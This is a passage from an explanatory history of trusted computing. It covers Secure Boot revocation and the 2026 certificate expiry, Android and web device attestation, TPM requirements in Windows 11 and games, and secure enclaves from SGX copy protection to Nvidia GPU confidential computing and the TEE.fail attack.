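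Bootkits declined partly because Windows became better at blocking malicious drivers and criminals found that ransomware made money without hiding below the operating system. But Secure Boot also made bootkits harder for ordinary criminals to install on the computers of millions of people who had never heard of it. TDL-4 could overwrite the start of a disk, whereas BlackLotus's developers needed a flaw in a program that Microsoft had signed.

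In January 2022, Microsoft repaired the flaw that BlackLotus later used. But the older, faulty version of the Windows boot manager still had a valid signature and was not on the deny list, so BlackLotus included a copy of it.

### Revoking and not revoking

The same problem had appeared on a larger scale in July 2020, when the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux distributions use. It endangered Windows users too, because their PCs trusted Microsoft's third-party certificate and would start a vulnerable copy of GRUB that an attacker had installed.

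Fixing GRUB was not enough, because the old copies would still start. Microsoft and the Linux distributions had to revoke them, which added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the deny list. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC sets aside for the list, so two more revocations of that size would nearly have filled it.

The shim's developers therefore devised a more compact method, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each bootloader carries a generation number, and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept. Suppose every distribution's GRUB is at generation 3 when somebody finds a serious flaw, and GRUB's developers release the fix as generation 4. Once the PC's minimum rises to 4, the shim refuses every older GRUB, whoever built it, and the PC stores one number instead of a hash for each copy.

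That saved space, but revocation could still stop a PC from starting. On 13 August 2024 Microsoft released a Windows update that raised the minimum to block copies of GRUB with a flaw known since 2022. Microsoft had meant to skip PCs that also ran Linux, but its test failed to recognise some of them. Linux would not start on those PCs, although Windows still worked. The failures affected users of Ubuntu, Debian and Linux Mint, among others, and stopped some Linux installation drives from working. Users usually recovered by switching Secure Boot off, at least temporarily. Microsoft released its final fix in May 2025.

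The Linux distributions were partly to blame, because some had not updated their loaders in two years. But the people who lost access to their computers were ordinary users, most of whom were not under attack. *Even Linux users should take a look at this Microsoft KB article* (Ullrich, 2024) had pointed them to one of Microsoft's Secure Boot notices eleven days earlier, but few people without a professional interest would have read it.

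Microsoft was more cautious when revocation threatened Windows itself. In May 2023 it patched a second flaw connected with BlackLotus, but, as Eclypsium stressed, the patch left the old boot managers trusted. Administrators had to activate the revocation manually. Microsoft delayed automatic revocation because it would also block older installation discs, recovery drives and backups.

Revoking a widely used faulty loader therefore stops some honest users' machines from working, but if Microsoft doesn't revoke it, an attacker can use it on any machine that trusts its signature, even if that machine is fully patched. A website can solve the equivalent problem for all its visitors by installing one new certificate, but a faulty bootloader is on millions of separate disks and USB drives, and each owner has to replace it before the revocation arrives.

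Delaying revocation can leave a vulnerability open for years. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 old Microsoft-signed shims that had decade-old flaws and that PCs still accepted. The certificate used to sign them had expired by then, but SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) explained that nobody had revoked the shims. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dated the problem to 2013 and reported Microsoft's fix in July 2026. Secure Boot has no equivalent of the public logs that exposed Symantec's certificates, so outsiders cannot easily check for old software that Microsoft signed and then overlooked.

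### Test keys in 813 models

Microsoft can use revocation to correct mistakes in the two lower stores. But the platform key is above Microsoft's keys in the hierarchy, and only the manufacturer can replace it remotely.

In July 2024 the security company Binarly revealed that manufacturers had shipped PCs with platform keys intended only for testing, a failure it called PKfail. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to much of the industry, had provided the keys as samples and labelled them "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had leaked the private half of one on GitHub. Eclypsium counted more than 813 affected models. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces a news report that lists HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu and Supermicro among the manufacturers.

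Anyone with the leaked key and control of an affected PC could rewrite the other three stores and then approve a bootkit as legitimate software. Manan and van der Hoeven had warned manufacturers about reusing keys. They compared using one key per PC, per model, per product line or per manufacturer, and noted that if a manufacturer used a single key, its theft would endanger every PC the company made. The test keys were worse than any of these options because competing manufacturers shared them.

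Owners had no obvious sign of trouble, since Windows reported that Secure Boot was on. In October 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a similar problem. About 200,000 Framework computers had shipped with a signed diagnostic tool that could disable the signature checks while Windows still reported that Secure Boot was working.

### The certificates expire

Every Windows PC sold since Windows 8 had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates from 2011. In 2026 they expired:

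| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | What it authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's key-exchange key | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allow and deny lists |
| Third-party certificate | 27 June 2026 | Linux shims, other non-Windows loaders, and firmware on graphics and network cards |
| Windows certificate | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader |

Machines without the 2023 replacements continued to start, because PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates. According to the Debian Wiki (2026), this is the behavior expected under the UEFI specification. Developers who discussed Edge's article gave good reasons for ignoring the dates: a PC's clock can drift or reset, and an intruder who controls the machine can set it to any date. If firmware did enforce the dates, graphics and network cards with old signatures would also have stopped working in June 2026. Edge's article opened with the claim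 that the Microsoft key Linux users rely on would expire in September 2025. Garrett, in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, called this claim misleading or simply wrong.

Microsoft will no longer use the old keys to sign anything new. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the new certificates no longer receives updates to the Windows boot manager, additions to the deny list, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process. Ordinary Windows updates still install. An expired web certificate stops working even if nobody has revoked it, but a PC with expired boot certificates still accepts all the old software and can no longer be updated to block any that is found to be dangerous.

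Microsoft issued its fix for the 11 forgotten shims about three weeks after its key-exchange key expired. According to Microsoft's description of the expiry, a PC without the new certificates could not receive a revocation of those shims.

Microsoft called the replacement the first global update of Secure Boot certificates on this scale. Microsoft needed each manufacturer to approve the new key-exchange key by signing it with the manufacturer's platform key. Richard Hughes, who runs the service that delivers firmware updates to Linux machines, told other developers in July 2025 that at least one manufacturer had lost the private half of its platform key. On his service, about 98% of key-exchange updates and 99% of allow-list updates succeeded. If the failures are independent, about 3% of PCs would fail at least one of the two. Hughes said that updates were more likely to fail on PCs with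 older firmware, often because the firmware had no unbroken stretch of storage left for the new keys.

iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns* reported that many PCs built since 2024 already had the new certificates, and Microsoft updated most home PCs automatically. Older machines often needed new firmware first, which manufacturers may provide only while they still support the model. Dell will not update two older generations of its PowerEdge servers, according to Eclypsium. Normal support for Windows 10 had ended in October 2025, and only some PCs running it were eligible for the new certificates. TechRadar's *Still using Windows 10?* quoted Microsoft's warning that PCs without them would enter a "degraded security state".

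The update also caused faults. Windows Latest (2026) reported failures on some PCs in March. In July Microsoft blocked a Secure Boot update on devices where it was failing. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, wrote that older devices that could no longer get manufacturer updates might be unable to install the new certificate. Microsoft again faced the revocation dilemma, because forcing the update could have damaged working machines and blocking it left them without future protection.

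By late October, all the 2011 certificates had expired and PCs without the new ones were still starting, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. Some machines certainly lack the new certificates, but their number is unknown. Microsoft has not published a count. In *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026), a notice to administrators dated 24 June, it said only that "many individuals and organizations" had finished updating.

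LWN's *Secure Boot certificate expiration is here*, written by a Microsoft employee, warned that Linux users could rely on old signed loaders for less time than it might appear. When a distribution fixes its shim, a PC needs the 2023 certificate to verify the new version. A PC with only the 2011 certificate will reject it, so the owner must keep using the faulty shim or turn Secure Boot off.

Another set of certificates, which Windows PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers, will expire in May and June 2027. This time the expiry will directly affect PCs running unsupported versions of Windows, which will stop receiving any updates from those servers, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

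Microsoft advises owners against turning off Secure Boot to get around the expired certificates. On most PCs they still can, as the Windows 8 rules once guaranteed, but the option is less useful than it was in 2012 because some popular online games now require Secure Boot.

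## Device checks as a condition of access, 2014 to 2026

The games are part of a wider change in which services inspect customers' devices before serving them. Schoen warned in 2003 that attestation would let services shut out competing software, no matter how well that software worked. He was writing about PCs, but Microsoft left attestation out of Vista, and the first mass-market test came on phones.

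### Android's integrity checks

Android's source code is public, and anyone may build an operating system from it. But only phones that Google has certified come with Google's own apps and Google Play services, a background program that many other apps need. Around 2014 Google began offering app makers SafetyNet, a check that reported whether a phone was certified and unaltered. By 2015 Google's payment app was blocking "rooted" phones, whose owners had given themselves full control of the operating system. Google announced a successor, Play Integrity, in 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

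For a banking app, Play Integrity works roughly like this:

1. The app asks Play services for a token and supplies a value tied to this request, so that nobody can reuse an old token.
2. Play services collects evidence about the phone, the operating system and the app, and Google's servers judge it.
3. Google returns a signed verdict. A phone can reach the "basic" level with an unlocked bootloader, which will start any operating system. The "device" level requires a certified phone and, from Android 13, proof from the hardware that the bootloader is locked and that it loaded a certified manufacturer's system. The "strong" level also requires recent security updates on newer versions.
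4. The bank's server reads the verdict and decides whether to go ahead.

Google promotes the service as protection against tampering and unauthorised access. Banks have reason to want it, since malware with full control of a phone can read the banking app's screen and approve payments. But the check also excludes people whose phones have no malware. Huawei's newer phones fail it because US sanctions have kept Google's services off them since 2019. Phones running alternative systems such as GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security and privacy protections, also fail it.

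GrapheneOS runs with a locked bootloader and its own signing key, so its problem is a lack of certification rather than tampering. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google Wallet still did not allow contactless payments on it in late November 2026. The strongest check requires a security update from the past year on Android 13 and later, but not on Android 12 and earlier. A certified phone last updated in 2019 can therefore pass while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) described a similar complaint that some GrapheneOS users could not log in to the financial app Revolut, although it still supported Android 9, from 2018. The check may still stop fraudsters who run thousands of fake phones on servers, but it is a poor measure of how secure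 a customer's phone is.

A Dutch dispute shows how a bank comes to rely on Google's verdict on a customer's phone. In October 2026 customers of ASN Bank began reporting that its app blocked some payments on uncertified phones. The payments used Wero, a European service that is replacing the Dutch system iDEAL. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), by the anoni.net community, collected replies that customers had received and posted. The bank told customers that alternative systems bypass or replace standard protections. Wero's operator said that Android's own hardware attestation could show where a key was stored, but not whether the app and the running system were intact.

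GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* disagrees, saying that the hardware can verify the firmware, operating system and app, so a bank only needs to add GrapheneOS's published keys to its list. The format of Android's attestation certificates supports this claim, because it has fields for the system's boot key, the bootloader's state and the app's identity. Wero's operator has a point about the *running* system, since the boot fields describe how the phone started. The operator also has a practical reason to prefer Google's service, because hardware attestation requires each bank to decide which systems to accept and keep the list current, whereas Google supplies one answer for the whole market.

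GrapheneOS now notifies users when an app runs the check and gives them a link to review the app. It has also suggested legal action against contractors it blames for the blocking, and argues that the restrictions break EU law. Some users have switched to other payment apps, such as Curve Pay in Europe, but Keverenge found the fewest alternatives in North America, where about 35% of the project's users live. Owners of rooted phones have long used programs that hide the changes or imitate an older model. Some have used attestation keys leaked from manufacturers, which Google revokes when it finds them. GrapheneOS refuses to imitate a certified phone because Google could break any such method at the next update.

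None of this has made Google retreat, and the checks are spreading to public services. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that the EU's age-verification project lists Google's and Apple's checks in its plans, and that a maintainer confirmed that hardware-bound attestation was mandatory. The checks are meant to stop people from copying a proof of age to other devices. Critics object to making a European public service depend on two American companies. For GrapheneOS users, this is the lock-in that Schoen predicted, because leaving Google's version of Android means losing services that would otherwise run.

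### Windows 11 and the TPM

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, and a processor from an approved list, mostly models from late 2017 onwards. It said the hardware would protect passwords, keys and disks. It also said that serious crashes had been 52% more common in its test programme on PCs below the standard.

Windows 11's list of approved processors excluded more machines than its TPM requirement did, though the TPM got most of the public blame. Microsoft had required manufacturers to put a TPM 2.0 in most new PCs since July 2016. Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking companies' computers, checked about 30 million Windows devices in 2021 and found approved processors in 44% and a suitable, active TPM in about 53%.

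People who knew how could easily get around the requirement. The Windows installer checks for the TPM locally and sends no attestation to a remote server. Microsoft published a setting that let owners upgrade PCs with an older TPM and an unapproved processor, though it warned that those PCs might not receive updates. Rufus, a free program, could prepare an installation drive that skipped the checks.

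Most owners had no pressing reason to act until Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. The research firm Canalys had estimated that 240 million PCs would lose their resale value because they could not run Windows 11. In November 2025, the chief operating officer of Dell, which sells replacements, told investors that about 500 million PCs could not run it. Both figures are estimates, but either would mean that the change affected far more people than any of the Android disputes.

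Consumer groups protested, and Microsoft changed the terms for staying on Windows 10. It offered home users another year of security updates, until 13 October 2026, for $30, or free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. It dropped the backup condition in the European Economic Area after a complaint by Euroconsumers. Businesses could pay for updates until October 2028. Microsoft did not relax its hardware requirement, and had called TPM 2.0 "non-negotiable" in December 2024.

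Windows 11's TPM requirement did not restrict which programs an owner could run. It affected control mainly indirectly, by letting software companies assume that nearly every Windows 11 customer had a TPM. Palladium had failed partly because few customers owned the hardware it needed.

### Games that demand a TPM

Game companies took advantage first. A cheating program in a shooting game can read the computer's memory to find opponents behind walls. Many companies responded with anti-cheat drivers that run inside the Windows kernel, and cheat makers then loaded their own code before the driver started. Secure Boot blocks some of that code. The TPM gives the company a hardware identity that is hard to fake, so a banned player cannot return simply by opening a new account. Game companies value the chip's unique key because it identifies the machine, which is why privacy advocates had objected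 to it.

Riot Games required Secure Boot and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 for *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6* in 2025, and Activision required both features for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* that November. Activision also used remote attestation, so a server, rather than the player's PC, checked whether the features were on.

The companies have published encouraging figures, but they are hard to interpret. EA said it had stopped 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first days of *Battlefield 6*'s public test, although players were already posting videos of cheaters. After launch, it reported that about 98% of matches were free of cheating. Activision said it had caught 97% of cheaters in its own test within 30 minutes of their first sign-in. These figures cover only the cheating each company detected, and neither company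 compared similar groups of players with and without the requirement.

The price of cheats is better evidence. Tom Chothia and colleagues at the University of Birmingham found in 2024 that cheats generally cost more for games with stronger defences, and *Valorant* was among the best protected. But they measured each game's defences as a whole, so the result does not show how much the TPM or Secure Boot contributed. Some determined cheaters now use an expansion card that reads the game's memory and passes it to a second computer, and Secure Boot does not prevent this. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that some motherboards failed to switch on their protection against such cards early enough during startup, and it began requiring some players to update their firmware.

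The requirements shut out people with older PCs and add another obstacle for Linux users, whom many anti-cheat systems already exclude. Other players have had to change firmware settings they had never seen. *Battlefield 6*'s technical director, Christian Buhl, said he wished the requirement were unnecessary, because it kept some people from playing. The game still sold more than seven million copies in three days.

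### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed bringing device checks to the web. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) used Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest, as models. A web page would request a signed verdict on the device from an "attester", usually part of the operating system, and the website's server would check the signature and respond according to the verdict. The engineers said this would help sites detect fake ad clicks, hijacked accounts and cheating in games without the invasive tracking that sites were using.

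The engineers acknowledged that websites might use the verdicts to exclude browsers or operating systems. They proposed a possible remedy called a "holdback", in which some devices that could supply a verdict would not do so. If the holdback covered 5% of visitors, a shop that turned away everyone without a verdict would lose 50,000 of every million customers with suitable devices, so it would have a reason to let everyone in. The engineers also admitted that a holdback would make the verdicts unsuitable for uses that needed a definite answer every time. EFF's *WEI?* objected that many sites would accept the loss, and that Google, which sells advertising, had a financial interest in keeping the percentage small.

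Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argued that the useful versions of the proposal would exclude people by design:

- A verdict on the device alone proves only that an attacker could afford one genuine phone, which could sign for a huge number of automated browsers.
- Limiting how often each phone may sign raises the attacker's costs, but does nothing about a person who cheats in a game on one genuine phone.
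- To stop that person, the site must know that the browser itself is unmodified, so it needs a list of approved browsers and extensions.
- Somebody who writes a new browser, or changes an old one, is not on the list.

The same list would have let a site refuse visitors who block advertisements. The engineers had not proposed this use, but sites would have had a strong financial motive for it.

Mozilla, the browser company Brave and EFF all opposed the plan. On 2 November 2023, Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering it. Google planned instead to test a much narrower check for web video and audio embedded in Android apps. The original proposal never launched, so nobody lost access through it.

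### Why only one proposal was stopped

Apple had already brought device checks to the web in 2022 with little protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a website verify that a visitor has a genuine Apple device without identifying the visitor. Mozilla (2026) objects that this still ties access to hardware under the manufacturer's control. But the only change iPhone owners saw was fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from bots, and few sites could risk turning away everyone without an Apple device.

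Google's plan was easier to fight because Google had to seek support for it in public, publishing the text and discussing it with other companies before any website could use it. A bank can add a check in a routine app update, and the customer learns of it from an error message. The anoni.net community, for example, could find no announcement from ASN about its check.

Other companies could also refuse to take part. If Firefox and Safari had not supplied verdicts, a website that required verdicts would have lost those browsers' users. But a bank loses little by excluding GrapheneOS users, who probably number in the hundreds of thousands, compared with more than three billion Android devices. Windows users could refuse for four years by staying on Windows 10, which postponed the dispute until many had bought new PCs anyway.

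Players notice when a game has fewer cheaters, which helps explain why they put up with the firmware changes. But a requirement can survive without a benefit that users notice. Most bank customers pass the Android check without knowing it exists, and they benefit only if it prevents fraud. The power to refuse access therefore looks more important than the benefit to users, although four cases are too few to be sure. Google said only that it withdrew in response to feedback, but it was also on trial that autumn over its monopoly in web search.

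The protest stopped a browser standard but not the wider practice of checking devices. In April 2026 Google announced Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to its reCAPTCHA puzzles. The system may prompt visitors it flags as suspicious to scan a QR code with a phone. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Android phones need Google Play services for this check. The QR code extends the phone check to desktop computers without requiring any browser maker's consent. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, EFF's Cory Doctorow (2026) judged the system as bad as the 2023 proposal.

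For now that judgement is premature, because Google calls the method experimental and still offers picture and sound puzzles as an alternative. Those puzzles may not last, as Mozilla points out that bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people. In a design that is still only a sketch, Mozilla proposes that sites limit how often each visitor may return, using other things that are costly to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. The site would learn only that the visitor was under its limit.

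### The missing reference values

Android's check works at scale because Google knows which systems it has certified. Game companies need to check only a few facts, such as whether Secure Boot is on. Checking that a PC started exactly the right software is much harder. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains why no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed.

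Every component that comes in several versions multiplies the number of acceptable final values. Some machines also load their components in an order that varies between starts, which changes the final value even if the software is the same. Most large systems therefore check the log of separate measurements, but somebody must still know what each entry means. An entry for firmware often gives only a memory address and a size. Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under confidentiality agreements, and Dell adds data in a format it has not documented. The hash does not cover the descriptions in the log, so an attacker can relabel an entry without changing the signed result.

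Since most manufacturers publish no reference values, each organisation records measurements from a machine it believes to be clean. If that machine is already infected, the infection will look normal in later checks. Some organisations have their security staff sign a new set of accepted values after every update. Others check only the TPM's identity, which proves which machine is responding but not what software it is running.

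Unmitigated Risk compares this with web certificates before public logs, and describes it as a coordination problem that manufacturers could solve. Chrome could refuse any certificate missing from the logs, but no customer has comparable power over every maker of PC firmware, which may be why manufacturers have not solved it. They would also bear the cost of publishing, although most of the benefit would go to their customers.

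*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a white paper by the research firm IDC, reports a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders about the key challenges of adopting secure enclaves, mostly in the cloud. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sponsored the paper. The most common answer was "validating attestation chains of trust", which 84.5% chose. Respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages add up to about 452%, or four and a half answers each. The survey therefore did not show that 84% of IT leaders consider attestation validation their top challenge, although that claim is widely repeated. Only 18% of the organisations were using secure enclaves in production, and the question did not concern ordinary PCs.

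Attestation is far more practical when one company controls both the hardware and the software. Apple publishes a record of every production version of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some AI requests from its devices. A customer's device sends data only to a server whose measurements match a published version. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also avoid the problem of checking many combinations of hardware and software, because each approved software image produces a single predictable measurement.

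A matching measurement shows only that the expected software is running, and outsiders may be unable to inspect that software. The FOSDEM conference talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024) recommended publishing source code that always compiles to an identical file, so that anyone can calculate the reference value independently. That does not help with closed firmware. *On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) proposes counting how many of an attestation's hashes a user cannot verify, so that buyers can see how much they must still take on trust.

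## Secure enclaves from desktop copy protection to AI data centres, 2015 to 2026

An enclave is easier to check remotely than a whole PC because it can hold a single program. Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its Skylake processors. SGX lets a program set aside a region of memory, the enclave, that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including Windows. The processor computes a hash of the code it loads there, so a distant server needs only one reference value to check each version of the program.

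Intel designed SGX for desktop PCs, and Unmitigated Risk lists copy protection among SGX's main uses. For copy protection, the enclave protected a film studio against the PC's owner, who was the assumed attacker.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray loses its processor

CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, told customers in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that copy-protected Ultra HD discs played on Windows only if the processor and the motherboard's firmware both supported SGX. The licence for software players required hardware to protect the video, and CyberLink said SGX was the only method available.

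In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation, but kept it in server chips. New PCs could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Updates could also stop playback on older PCs, because new Intel drivers might no longer support SGX. CyberLink advised customers to keep a processor from the seventh to tenth generations. It also advised them to check that SGX would still work before they updated Windows or an Intel driver, so copy protection gave owners a reason to put off security updates.

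What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* predicted that the change would affect few people, since few PCs had disc drives. Ordinary Blu-ray discs still played. Intel did not reverse its decision, and in September 2024 it was still telling customers that newer processors could not play Ultra HD discs. This was a form of lock-in for the people affected, because playing their film collections on a PC depended on a processor feature that Intel no longer sold to consumers.

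An enclave can also lose much of its usefulness while the chip still works. With early SGX hardware, a remote party relied on an Intel service to confirm that an attestation came from a genuine processor. Intel closed that service on 2 April 2025 and directed users to newer ones. Intel said many of the products that had used the old service were no longer supported.

### Renting a computer from the attacker

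A company that rents a server has much the same problem as a film studio, because its secrets are on somebody else's machine and the people who run that machine can normally read them. Confidential computing uses enclaves to stop them from doing so. Schneier (2025) explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. As with copy protection, the enclave has to guard against the machine's owner, but here the owner also sells the protection and wants it to work.

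SGX had an early success with the messaging service Signal, which uses it to tell people which of their contacts have Signal without its servers seeing those contacts. Most companies found SGX awkward because early enclaves had at most 128 megabytes of memory and programmers had to split each program into protected and unprotected parts. The need to rewrite programs had already contributed to the failure of Palladium.

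AMD therefore extended the protection to whole virtual machines in 2016, and Intel did so later. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run many of them. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that it never shares with the *hypervisor*, the software that manages virtual machines. Customers can move their existing programs into such a machine without changing them.

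The list of assumed attackers had grown to include the provider's administrators, any intruder who took over the hypervisor, and other customers whose programs ran on the same processor. Programs that share a processor can sometimes extract one another's secrets through *side channels*, clues such as timing or memory use that leak even if the encryption holds. Researchers published the first such attacks on SGX in 2017. Some vulnerable machines still passed attestation for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022, much as PCs kept starting faulty bootloaders that Microsoft had not revoked.

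### Nvidia extends the enclave to AI chips

AI gave confidential computing a much larger market. Most AI computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the most valuable data on them is often a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A company that runs its model on rented GPUs has to trust the provider not to copy the weights.

Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, added the necessary parts over several generations. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces them back to the V100, which checked its firmware for tampering. Later generations encrypted the firmware, then added a separate microcontroller that could reject revoked versions. The H100, Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, followed in 2023.

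To provide this protection, the H100 needs an Intel or AMD processor running a protected virtual machine, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. Nvidia therefore adds anyone who can read or alter that traffic to its list of assumed attackers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) pointed out that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

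In March 2026 Nvidia published a design for data centres in which a server releases the key to a model's weights only after the hardware passes attestation. An AI company could install its model on a customer's own machines and still keep the customer from copying it. The design is a form of copy protection and, as with earlier protection for films, the assumed attacker is the owner of the machine.

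### What an Nvidia GPU can prove

Nvidia has published little about how its GPU enclaves work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process by intercepting exchanges between an H100 and its drivers. Attestation works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and certifies it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. It then combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which it uses for attestation.
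3. A verification program in the customer's virtual machine sends a challenge. It checks a chain of five certificates that leads to Nvidia's root, and asks Nvidia's server whether any of them has been revoked.
4. The GPU signs a report containing the challenge and 64 records for measurements of its firmware and settings.
5. The program downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
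6. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

Nvidia has largely solved the problem of missing reference values for its own products. The IETF wiki describes a public service that supplies them for its GPUs and some of its network equipment. Like Apple, Nvidia controls both the hardware and the software. Customers still need a separate check of the Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its attestation service.

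Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the result of an attestation can contain:

| Question | Does the attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which model? | Yes |
| Which individual chip is it? | Yes, by a unique identifier |
| Do its firmware and driver match Nvidia's reference values? | Yes |
| Are its Secure Boot and debugging functions on or off? | Yes |
| Where is it? | No |
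| Who owns or rents it? | No |
| What program is it running? | No |
| How much computation has it done? | No |

The unanswered questions are the ones an export-control agency would ask, though some answers could come from elsewhere. The processor's attestation covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, so a customer can prove to a business partner that it started an agreed program. Some proposals for checking a chip's location begin with its identity key. But the operator can leave confidential computing off, and turning it on makes computation harder to measure. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the full mode disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. An agency would want those counters on to measure how much training a chip had done.

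Outsiders have examined little of this hardware, so the absence of a published break of the GPU's own keys is weak evidence that those keys are secure. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million addresses in the H100's control area. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not publicly documented what each one does. They also found that some details of the messages between processor and GPU were unencrypted, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

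### Does repurposing cause the gaps?

Ryan Hurst, who took part in the reforms of web certificates and writes Unmitigated Risk, argues that enclaves are insecure because companies moved them into settings they were not designed for. In his account, a company adopts an existing technology because a purpose-built one would take years. It works well enough to spread, and customers come to depend on it. By the time researchers have documented its weaknesses, it is hard to replace. He gives the example of text messages, which were not designed to prove a person's identity but which banks and websites adopted for login codes.

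Hurst lists five assumptions that he thinks held in the original uses and failed in the cloud:

- The attacker does not share a processor with the victim.
- The machine's owner is not the adversary.
- Nobody can reach the root keys in the hardware.
- Somebody else will work out how to verify attestations.
- Nobody will notice the cost in speed.

He persuasively distinguishes desktop enclaves, which ran beside the computer owner's programs, from cloud enclaves, which may run beside a stranger's. He is also right that speed matters more in the cloud. A small delay caused by security defences does not matter to someone watching a film, but across thousands of servers it costs money, which gives operators a reason to switch the defences off.

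His assumption about the owner fits SGX badly, because by his own description the attacker in the copy-protection case was the machine's owner. The root keys were also not safe on consumer machines, the kind SGX was made for. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. No update can replace a key built into the hardware. Nobody has shown the same attack on current server chips.

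AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines are another difficulty for Hurst's explanation, because the companies designed them for the cloud and researchers have still broken them. In 2026 one group reconstructed, word for word, what users had typed to a language model inside an Intel-protected virtual machine, without breaking the encryption. Tom's Hardware reported another attack that let a malicious cloud operator forge AMD attestations without physically touching the server. Hurst replies that these designs still share hardware with the hypervisor. That is true, but it attributes the failures to shared hardware, whether or not anyone repurposed the technology.

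Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, introduced in 2020, are Hurst's main exception. Amazon built a small hypervisor for the purpose. Each enclave has its own share of the hardware, with no permanent storage or network connection, and even the customer's main virtual machine cannot read its contents. This isolation avoids many side channels. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Nitro does not encrypt memory and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

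Apple's Private Cloud Compute also does well by Hurst's standards. Apple publishes a record of its server software and gives researchers a virtual environment to examine it in. Outsiders can check Apple's claims about the software, but Apple also supplies the hardware and runs the service.

Both systems suggest that designing for the actual use helps, especially with verification. They do not show how much the design alone helps, because each also relies on a single company to build the system and operate it honestly. That reliance can be acceptable to Amazon's and Apple's customers, but not to an agency trying to police the operator of a data centre.

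### TEE.fail

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines using equipment that cost under $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, is named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. It requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a dishonest operator would have both.

Someone with such a key can sign a statement that an enclave is protecting a program when it is not. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. That level means the processor appears genuine and up to date. A careful customer would also compare the measurements with reference values, but a forger can copy the correct values just as easily.

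The attack also undermined trust in GPU attestation, because Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the processor. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that attackers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without enclave protection. A customer might then send private data or model weights to a machine whose operator could read them. The stolen keys came from processors, not GPUs, so a GPU's signature still identifies a genuine chip, but customers can no longer rely on it to show that the rest of the system is protected.

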